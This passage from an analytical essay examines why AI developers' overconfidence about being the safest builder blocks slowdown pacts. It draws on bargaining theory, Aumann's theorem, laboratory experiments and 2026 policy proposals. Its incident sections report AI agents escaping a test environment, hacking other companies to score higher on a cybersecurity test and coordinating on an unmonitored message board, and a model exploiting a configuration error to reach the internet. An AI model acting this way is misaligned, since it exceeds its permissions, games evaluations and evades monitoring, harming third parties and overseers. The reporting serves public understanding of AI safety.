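| 80% / 50% | 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 80% / 80% | 3/4 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 80% / 68% | 3/4 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
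| 80% / 50% | 3/4 | 0.65 | 0.665 |

In this example, it takes both beliefs to destroy the wish for a pact. A developer that expects to win but thinks its rival equally safe doesn't mind who wins, so racing only adds danger. A developer that thinks itself safer but expects even odds gains nothing from an all-out race either. If w is its chance of winning that race, g the perceived gap and c the safety cost of racing, it prefers racing when

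(w − 1/2) × g > c.

If the gap is 30 points and the loss is 6 points, a developer comes out ahead only if its chance of winning, w, is above 70%. If the gap is 12 points and the loss is the same, even a developer certain of winning would only break even.

Each developer gives itself a 3/4 chance of being first. Only one can be first, so at least one estimate is too high. When two rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one, as they do here, it is called mutual optimism. If the two developers are in fact equally fast and equally safe, turning down the pact lowers the chance of a good outcome by 6 percentage points.

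Developers with the same beliefs might still accept a different pact, one that slowed them both without changing their positions. Each would still expect to win three times in four and would rate the pact at 0.725. Both would sign gladly, partly because each expected to win. One of them would be disappointed, but even a developer that found its real chance was 1/4 would still prefer the pact, rating it at 0.575 and an all-out race at 0.515.

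### Dividing control

An agreement to slow down leaves open who will win. Other deals settle this in advance by giving each side a share of the profits or of the decisions about how to use the AI. Suppose the prize is worth 100 if the two sides share it peacefully, but only 80 to the winner if they race, because racing wastes money and adds danger. A side that gives itself a 60% chance of winning expects 48 from a race and will accept any share above that. If both sides give themselves 60%, they need just over 96 in total, so a deal is possible. If both give themselves 70%, they need more than 112, and no division of 100 can satisfy them. When the two estimates are equal, a deal is possible only if they are below 62.5%.

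In this case, confidence about winning is enough to prevent a deal, even if both sides agree that they are equally safe. A real lead does not prevent a deal if both sides recognise it. For example, if they agree that one side has an 80% chance of winning and the other has 20%, they need 64 and 16 out of 100 to accept a deal, which leaves 20 to bargain over.

The more of the prize both sides expect a race to destroy, the more room they have for a deal. If they expect it to destroy half, they can find an acceptable split however confident each is of winning. If they expect it to destroy only 5%, the limit on how confident both can be while still reaching a deal falls from 62.5% to about 53%. Developers that underestimate the danger of racing therefore need to agree much more closely about who would win.

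### Why mergers are harder than slowdowns

A deal in which one developer leads and the other helps requires much more of the helper than an equal slowdown does. In the two-developer example, B thinks A's AI has a 50% chance of turning out well even if A is cautious, so helping A is worth 0.5 to B, while racing is worth 0.59. B would agree only if it thought its help and the extra time would raise A's chance to at least 59%. If B also expected to win an all-out race three times in four, that threshold would rise to 66.5%.

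Tossing a coin to decide who leads would be worth 0.65 to each, the same as the pact. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), notes that Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He argues that rivals can make most prizes divisible through payments, turn-taking or lotteries, though custom or domestic politics may rule these out. A company's board seems unlikely to let a coin toss decide who leads in building superintelligence, and a government even less so.

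The partners in a merger also have to agree on how much each contributes. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites research in which husbands and wives overestimated their own contributions to chores such as cooking and cleaning. If two labs each expected to supply 60% of a joint project's value and wanted a matching share, they would together claim 120% of it.

The helper also takes a risk after signing. Once it has handed over its researchers and computing power, it can do little to enforce its share, and a leader with superintelligence might not need to keep its promises. In an equal slowdown, by contrast, both sides keep their laboratories and can start again if the other cheats.

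### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance" of the rival succeeding within two years. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

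The promise is unusual because the rival doesn't have to do anything in return. But the Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI presumably decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI. A company that overrates itself could misjudge any of these. It might believe that it is slightly ahead, so no rival is about to get there "before we do", or that its rivals are too careless to qualify for help. The two-year figure is also only an example of a trigger, and OpenAI did not explain whose estimate would count.

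OpenAI once presented the clause as a real safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it, along with a cap on investors' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's commitment to step aside still holds. In April 2026 Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five new principles and did not mention the commitment. He wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported this as the end of the commitment. But in June OpenAI's website still carried the Charter with the clause in it, while OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. Altman had promised to be transparent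 about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but his statement does not explain why the clause is missing.

There is a reasonable argument against OpenAI joining its strongest competitor. The merger might make the race safer, but it would leave the winner with one fewer rival to restrain it. Altman wrote that it would be much better for people to hold power over AI in a decentralised way than for a handful of companies to control superintelligence. He also wrote that no lab can ensure a good future alone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single best builder. However, a company that rejects mergers for this reason could still accept an equal slowdown.

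### Mutual optimism and war

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether mutual optimism can cause wars that both sides would rather avoid. In Fearon's example, two states can divide $100 between them or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. If each is sure it would win, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no split can give both that much. If the two sides are equally confident, no split satisfies both once each puts its chance of winning above 70%.

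Fearon asked how rational leaders could disagree so much about their chances in a war. His explanation was that each side has secrets. Leaders might also disagree because emotion misleads them, or because the problem is so complex that experts with the same facts reach different conclusions, but he didn't count either as fully rational. Yet a rational leader knows that the other side has secrets too, so she should doubt her own estimate. Both sides could gain by sharing what they know and settling, so Fearon argued that the real cause of war is whatever stops them from doing so.

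His answer is that each side has reasons to mislead the other. It can exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide its strength to keep a military advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a one-in-two chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia trusted in its strength and refused to make real concessions. In July 1914 the Russians told Germany that they would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but German leaders expected bluster from St Petersburg and discounted the warning.

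AI developers also have reasons to exaggerate or hide their progress. A developer that claims to be a year ahead may get better terms in an agreement, while one that hides its best model can keep its lead. Every developer would also like its rivals to think it is safe, so the rivals have little reason to believe a developer that merely says it is.

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational opponents. They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice rolls a 4, which beats three of the six numbers Bob could have and loses to only two. But Bob will not play with a low number, so if he agrees, he probably has at least a 4. Her 4 can then tie at best, and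 even a 5 would be as likely to lose as to win. She should therefore play only with a 6. Bob reasons the same way, so they would play only if both had a 6. They would then tie and still pay the fee, so they never play.

If war works like this, a rival's willingness to fight is evidence that one is less likely to win. Fey and Ramsay prove that two rational states with a common prior will not fight out of mutual optimism if war is costly, either can choose a settlement instead, and both know that war is about to begin. The result holds even for leaders who sometimes ignore unwelcome information.

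Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that no state can impose peace on an enemy that prefers to fight. In their model, one state makes a final offer to a rival that may be strong or weak. Suppose they are dividing 100, a strong rival would win a war 75% of the time and a weak one 25%, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. A strong rival will then accept no less than 65, and a weak one no less than 15. If the first state offers 65, it ensures peace and keeps 35. If it offers 15, it keeps 85 when the rival is weak, but when the rival is strong it fights a war worth 15 to it. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the low offer is worth 50 on average, so it offers 15. It would offer 65 only if it thought the rival was more than 71% likely to be strong. War happens when the first state is optimistic enough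 to make the low offer and the rival is optimistic because it really is strong.

Fey and Ramsay had suggested that leaders with a hotline would avoid such a war, because after the refusal one of them would call with a better offer. Slantchev and Tarar point out that if a satisfied state could always prevent war by prolonging the talks, it would never have to concede anything. In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay argue that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

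The AI race resembles Slantchev and Tarar's model in that a developer can race without its rival's consent. But unlike in a war, companies can keep negotiating while they compete, until one of them finishes. A refused offer need not end the talks, and a developer whose rival turns down generous terms has some reason to think the rival is stronger than it had supposed.

### Agreeing to disagree

Fey and Ramsay's argument is related to a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Fearon summarises the theorem as the claim that rational people cannot "agree to disagree". If two people have a common prior, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

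Suppose A and B both start out 50% confident that A is the safer developer. Each then runs a private study that is right 70% of the time. A's study favours A and B's favours B, so A's confidence rises to 70% and B's falls to 30%. If they honestly tell each other their new estimates, each can work out what the other's study found. The two studies cancel out, and both return to 50% without exchanging any documents.

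The proof works by averaging. Suppose it is common knowledge that A's estimate is 70% and B's is 30%. Many situations are consistent with their common knowledge, and A may be able to tell some of them apart. But A's estimate is 70% in every one, so A's average over all of them is 70%. By the same reasoning, B's average over the same situations is 30%. This is a contradiction, because two people with a common prior must have the same average over the same situations.

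In the AI industry, the disagreement is hardly a secret, because the companies can read each other's claims to be the responsible one. If the theorem described them, they should have moved towards agreement by now. They may not have done so for several reasons:

- They may have started with different priors, for example about whether a commercial company can be trusted with AGI. Fey and Ramsay concede that their own result can fail in that case.
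- They may doubt that their rivals' public claims are honest estimates.
- They may think their rivals are biased, in which case a rival's confidence tells them little.
- They may disagree about what a good outcome is, which no exchange of evidence has to settle.

A developer can use any of these to dismiss its rival's opinion, and its rival can do the same. But under the theorem, a developer that considers its rivals' researchers about as intelligent and honest as its own still has to explain why their confidence should count for less.

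### Self-serving estimates in the laboratory

Bargaining experiments show that people can disagree in their own favour even when they have the same evidence. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony adapted from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both knew that a judge had read the same pages and decided on an award, and each could earn a reward for guessing the amount accurately. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they failed to settle, the judge's award applied, which turned out to be $30,560.

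Plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award were on average almost twice as high as defendants', and pairs whose guesses were further apart were much more likely to fail to settle. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a test of whether this link arose only because stubborn people both guess selfishly and bargain badly. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the case, and others only afterwards. Those who learned afterwards showed no self-serving bias and settled more often, so knowing one's side while reading the evidence seems to distort how one reads it.

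*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment on computers. Participants who knew their roles in advance again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference in settlement. The bias probably matters, but perhaps less than the original experiment suggested.

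*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested whether people could overcome this overconfidence. It used the same lawsuit with 98 business students, whose results affected their grades. Before negotiating, about half of the pairs read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

| | No list | Listed their own weaknesses |
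|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Across all pairs, the predictions of the judge's award had differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. The exercise worked without anyone showing the list to the other side. In the researchers' earlier work, just telling people about the bias had not helped. Those participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Each AI company can likewise read about overconfidence and think of its competitors rather than itself.

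The difference in settlements comes from only ten failures to settle, about nine without the list and one with it. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. But other studies found similar patterns. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that simulated strikes lasted longer when negotiators had more biased ideas of a fair result, and that more background information made the bias worse. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study that found bias among experienced negotiators too, in the other districts that Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards chose for comparison. AI companies can also choose their comparisons, and OpenAI looks much safer beside xAI than beside Anthropic.

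Such a bias could be larger among AI developers than it was among these students. Developers don't share the same evidence, no judge has already decided the right answer, and they aren't charged for every five minutes they go without agreeing. They do have more reason than the students to be careful, though the teachers' negotiators also had a real stake in the outcome.

### When optimism does not delay a deal

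Two sides can reach agreement even if both remain too optimistic. In 2003 the economist Muhamet Yildiz studied a model in which two people bargain over a prize that shrinks with every round of delay. Making offers gives a bargainer power in such models, and each person overestimates how often they will get to make the next one. Yildiz proved that if both will remain optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately.

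Suppose the prize is worth 100 and shrinks by 5% with each round of delay, and each side thinks it has a 90% chance of making the next offer. If the next round is the last, whoever makes that offer can take everything. Each side therefore values waiting at 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, and no split of 100 today can give both sides that much.

If the bargaining can continue indefinitely, making the next offer is worth much less, because whoever makes it will have to give nearly half of the prize to a rival that is just as optimistic about the round after. In this example, waiting is worth about 48.6 to each side. Together they need about 97 to agree, so they can divide the 100 today.

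For AI, this suggests that confidence does the most harm when the sides expect a decisive moment soon. A developer that thinks it will win within a year has a reason to hold out. Years earlier, the same developer might have settled, because it would have expected a long struggle with an equally stubborn rival. But the comparison is loose, because a developer that wins the race might be able to take the prize without its rival's consent, which neither bargainer in Yildiz's model can do.

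### Why a few leaders do not simply agree

Katja Grace, who argued that rushing can be the losing move in AI, has asked why the people in charge find it so hard to stop. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have all warned that AI could be catastrophic. They are rich, clever and effective, and Hassabis was once on a champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making alliances. If the four of them decided on a mutual pause, she thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police it. China's leader would have to agree too, but she asks whether anyone has seriously tried to persuade him.

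One reply is that the leaders' power depends partly on investors and parent companies. These backers support Altman, Amodei and Hassabis because they expect progress, and might replace a leader who stopped. This better explains why one company would not pause alone than why all of them could not pause together. If a pact bound every lab, investors could not move their money to a faster one, though they might take it out of AI.

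Musk also has reason to be cautious, because his earlier deal with Altman, the founding of OpenAI, ended in court. Distrust based on experience may be justified, and asking him to think less highly of himself would not remove it.

Another reply is that some leaders may prefer a gamble to a share. Suppose two companies could each take a guaranteed half of the future or race for all of it. Each has a 49% chance of winning the race, and there is a 2% chance that the race destroys everything. A leader who values each additional share equally would take the half. Only a leader who thought total control was more than twice as good as half would prefer to race. Fearon assumes that leaders rarely think this way, and compares those who do to compulsive gamblers.

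The remaining reason to refuse a pact is overconfidence, either about winning or about how badly a particular rival would do. Suppose a developer did not think itself especially safe and gave itself a 50% chance of building beneficial AI, but gave its rival no chance. Suppose also that racing would lower the chance of beneficial AI by 6 points. The developer would then refuse a pact that gave both an equal chance of winning if it thought its chance of winning an all-out race was above 62%.

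Overconfidence is a bigger obstacle to a pact when more leaders must agree to it. If five leaders each had an 80% chance of accepting, and decided independently, all five would accept only about 33% of the time. Because every leader must accept, the one most confident of winning without a pact decides whether there is one, much as the most optimistic group decides whether a project goes ahead in the unilateralist's curse.

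Nobody outside the companies knows how much each of these explanations matters. Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks in January 2026 suggest that both men want a pause and doubt that anyone could enforce it. But a leader risks nothing by supporting a pause that he does not expect to happen. His response to an actual offer, with credible enforcement and terms that left every company's position unchanged, would be better evidence, because he could no longer explain a refusal by saying that his rivals would not stop.

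## What could correct the belief, or make agreement possible despite it

A developer that believes it is the safest builder could stop racing if it learned that its advantage is smaller than it thought. It could also join an agreement worth having even if its belief is true. In the two-developer example, evidence that cut the perceived gap from 30 percentage points to less than 6 would make each developer cautious whatever the other did. An enforceable slowdown would have the same effect even if the perceived gap stayed at 30 points.

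### Evidence that rivals could share

The perceived gap is a difference between two estimates, so evidence about one company cannot settle it. If an evaluator finds that Anthropic's safeguards work well, Anthropic's staff still learn nothing about OpenAI's. The same people would have to run the same tests at every lab, and the labs would have to agree on the tests before seeing the results. Otherwise, each lab could decide afterwards that the tests it passed were the important ones.

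Incident reports are hard to compare because a lab that monitors its systems closely will find more to report. Suppose one lab has 10 incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, while another has 20 and detects 20%. The first reports eight and the second reports four, so the second looks safer even though it had twice as many incidents. A fair comparison needs evidence about how each lab looks for incidents as well as how many it finds.

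Voluntary reports can also arrive late. The Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national healthcare system, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

Superintelligence may arrive only once, but AI agents now escape from test environments often enough for companies to forecast escapes and check their forecasts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 such escapes. If every lab predicted how many escapes it and its rivals would have in the next quarter, a few quarters of results would show which labs overrated themselves. Companies could also write down the best case that a rival is safer, copying the exercise that helped Babcock and colleagues' students settle.

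### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Fortune (2026) reports that they had coordinated for months on a message board that OpenAI was not monitoring.

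Rivals soon learned far more about this failure than companies usually reveal. That month, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies had demanded details. In late August, OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out the investigation. The incident is therefore a test of whether shared evidence changes what AI companies believe.

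In response to the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer (eWeek, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI was also responding to early evidence, noted by SmarterX, that a forthcoming model, Astra, might cross the company's most serious threshold for cybersecurity risk.

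In September OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company now monitors every training run and has moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources out of training.

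Pauses and lost computing power are expensive, so they are better evidence of a changed belief than any statement. But they suggest only that OpenAI now thinks the danger is greater, not that it thinks less of itself relative to other labs. Chen blamed the known escapes on a few models and on flawed test procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. Someone who accepts that explanation can conclude that the company has stopped being careless.

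OpenAI also kept launching products. On 29 September, during the second pause, it presented a range of tools to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, but has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it places in its "Critical" tier for cybersecurity. By then it had added safeguards, including a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI seems to have become more worried about its methods but no less determined to stay at the frontier.

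### Acting as if it had happened to everyone

The incident should also have changed beliefs at companies that had no part in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

How much another lab should learn from the incident depends on how similar the labs are. Suppose a lab's methods are at first equally likely to be sound, with a 5% chance of a serious escape each year, or flawed, with a 50% chance. One lab then has an escape and another does not.

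| | Lab with a clean record: chance of an escape next year | Lab that had the escape |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab's methods are independent | 21% | 46% |
| Both labs use the same methods | 43% | 43% |

Before the escape, each lab's chance was 27.5%. If the labs' methods are unrelated, the lab with the clean record can reasonably feel safer than before, and sees a 25-point gap between itself and its rival. If they use the same methods, the rival's accident is strong evidence that both labs' methods are flawed, and the gap disappears. Real labs fall in between, but they train their models in broadly similar ways, which supports Amodei's advice.

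Anthropic followed this advice only in part. As an immediate step, Amodei committed the company to admitting outside evaluators, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His view of Anthropic's role also changed little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) acknowledged many mistakes but wrote that the company's record "validates the overall strategy" of building AI carefully itself to reduce everyone's risk.

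### When information makes a race safer

Evidence about safety can reduce the perceived gap, but evidence about capability can make a race more dangerous. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model of technology races, the effect of evidence about capability depends on how much luck determines who wins.

A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Two states care only about winning safely. There are three equally likely cases: the states are level, the first is so far ahead that cutting precautions could not change who wins, or the second is that far ahead. If they are level, a state raises its chance of winning by 15 percentage points for each tenth of full precautions it gives up.

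If neither state knows which case is real, both take full precautions. Each has a chance of winning safely of

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5,

and giving up a tenth of its precautions would lower that to

1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.495.

If both learn that they are level, the same cut in precautions raises a state's chance from 0.5 to 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585. Both therefore keep cutting until each takes only a third of full precautions and the risk of disaster is 67%. If they learn that one is far ahead, the leader has no reason to cut. Since the states are level one time in three, revealing the truth raises the average risk from zero to 22%.

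Now suppose luck matters more, so that giving up a tenth adds only 5 points. A level state that cut its precautions would move from 0.5 to 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495. It would therefore not cut them, and the information would do no harm.

Once companies agree to slow down, each needs to know whether the others are complying, because a company that hid its capabilities could race ahead in secret. One solution is for an evaluator to see everything at each company and tell the others only whether it kept its promise. Rivals would then know enough to stay in the agreement without learning exactly how close the race was.

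### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has started to do something like this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment. METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove sensitive findings.

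Under this arrangement, METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The model above gives that reason some support if the race is close. However, a rival that reads the assessment cannot check the reasoning, so it has to trust METR's judgement. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers know roughly what is missing.

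Evidence can also be unclear to people who have full access to it. METR wrote that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Two companies could therefore read the same full report and each still think it confirmed their belief that they were the safer one.

### What the petition asked for

The other approach is to make agreement possible without asking anyone to change their opinion of their employer. The petition *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison). According to Fortune (2026), a slowdown would have to be verifiable and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

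On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the signatory list as *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The petition's signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Amodei, Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic less than two months later. Anthropic endorsed the petition as a company, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, Axios reports.

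People at rival labs could sign the same petition because it leaves open which lab is safest. An employee who thinks only Anthropic can be trusted has as much reason to want all labs to slow down as one who trusts nobody. But signing required little of them, because the petition calls for tools that could slow development without committing any company to use them or specifying what would trigger a slowdown.

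### Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had started to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, about as misaligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps, and in November he added an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing frontier development as a whole.

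| Proposal | Does it need trust in rivals? | Who would verify it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No, since a company can admit them alone | The evaluators, within limits the company sets | METR works inside Anthropic; five other companies have pledged to use outside evaluators or auditors |
| Coordination among companies in democracies | Yes if it is voluntary, much less if the law binds everyone | Embedded evaluators, with government support | A voluntary accord on safety, with no limit on speed |
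| Global coordination | Little trust in motives, but confidence that cheating would show | Nobody yet | A US–China channel for incidents and regular talks |
| Legislation | Little, because the rules would bind everyone | Auditors and evaluators, backed by government | A proposal; Anthropic has taken some first steps voluntarily |

Evaluators are the first step because the other steps depend on them. A company that distrusts its rivals will not slow down on their word, but it might if people it trusts work inside every lab. The arrangement is one-sided for now. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, but Basu reports that it is one page long and that President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

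Limits on development speed would do more to stop a race than audits would. In Gan's model, labs that had to spend more on safety responded by racing faster, which offset part of the benefit. A speed limit would prevent that response, but it is the hardest of these rules to write because it needs a way to measure progress and keep companies from hiding it.

A company could agree to any of these proposals without admitting that a rival is as safe as it is. This makes the proposals easier to accept, but they don't correct the belief, so if an agreement broke down, each company would have the same reason to race as before.

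### Competition law

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He did not name the laws, but competition law is an obvious obstacle. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty has a similar rule. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and could see a promise by rival labs to delay their best models as such an agreement.

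AI companies that agreed to slow down together might not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by saying that racing is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers made a similar argument for a professional rule that stopped them from competing on price. They said that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a private group could not overrule Congress by claiming that competition was harmful.

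The law still allows a company to slow down on its own, and competitors may publish safety research or work together on technical standards if these do not become a cover for restricting output. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for regulation, even if it would limit competition. The Supreme Court recognised this protection in 1961 in a dispute between railways and trucking companies. A joint petition therefore carries little legal risk, while a private pact among the same companies could carry a lot.

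If a law set the limit, the companies would be obeying a common rule instead of agreeing with each other. Congress could also exempt a supervised safety agreement. Either would take time, and until then companies that prefer not to slow down can use the legal risk as an excuse.

### Who should set the pace

Critics object that companies should not design the rules for their own race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

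Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money might come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, they may hope to be hired by the company they evaluate. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

Anthropic has partial answers. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Amodei asked governments from the start to require evaluators at every frontier company, and his November principles would make that a legal requirement. This answers the charge that he wants only self-regulation, but it doesn't address Karpf's worry about who drafts the law. The evidence missing from METR's assessment also supports Karpf, because the company under review decided what the public could see.

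Critics also say that safety rules protect the companies already in front. A $20 million audit is a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions but could ruin a new one. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". When Anthropic called in June for a way to slow AI down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

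However, different rules would help different companies. Testing requirements cost small companies more in proportion to their size. A limit on the most capable models mainly restrains the leader, because companies behind it can keep advancing until they reach the limit. So one way to judge a leading company's sincerity is to see whether it still supports such a limit when a bill specifies what the limit would be.

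Amodei replies more broadly that companies do copy good practices under pressure. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have told them. This is weak evidence because he is describing his own company's influence, but outsiders could check it by asking the recruits and the other companies.

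### Losing ground to China

The most common objection to any American slowdown is that China would catch up. Axios reports that labs and policymakers fear this, and that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. Amodei shares this fear. He wrote that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, and he wants to keep chip export restrictions while the United States and China negotiate.

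A lead limits how much time a country can gain by slowing down alone. Suppose American labs are 12 months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The lead lasts 24 months, in which the Americans make 12 months of progress, so they gain 12 months for safety work. If they stopped completely, the lead would last 12 months and they would again gain 12. In general, with a lead of L and a speed of k times the normal one, the time gained is

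L / (1 − k) − kL / (1 − k) = L.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. American companies could take that time without China also slowing down only if their lead is at least that long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent estimates that China is probably many years behind, which would leave plenty of time, but a lead of a few months would leave almost none. This assumes that Chinese labs advance at their own pace. If they depend on copying American models, slower progress in America would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

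A slowdown that included China would not have this limit, but it would need verification that both governments accept. Some experts quoted by Fortune suggest something like nuclear arms control. The 2026 talks have produced a way to report incidents, which could supply some shared evidence, but no way to check how fast either country is developing AI.

Coordination among democracies would also turn a belief in one's own company into a belief in one's own country. American labs would no longer have to settle which of them was the safest, but they would still be assuming that all of them were safer than their Chinese rivals. The Future of Life Institute's grades only partly support that assumption. The three highest-ranked companies are American or American-owned, but xAI scored lower than both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.
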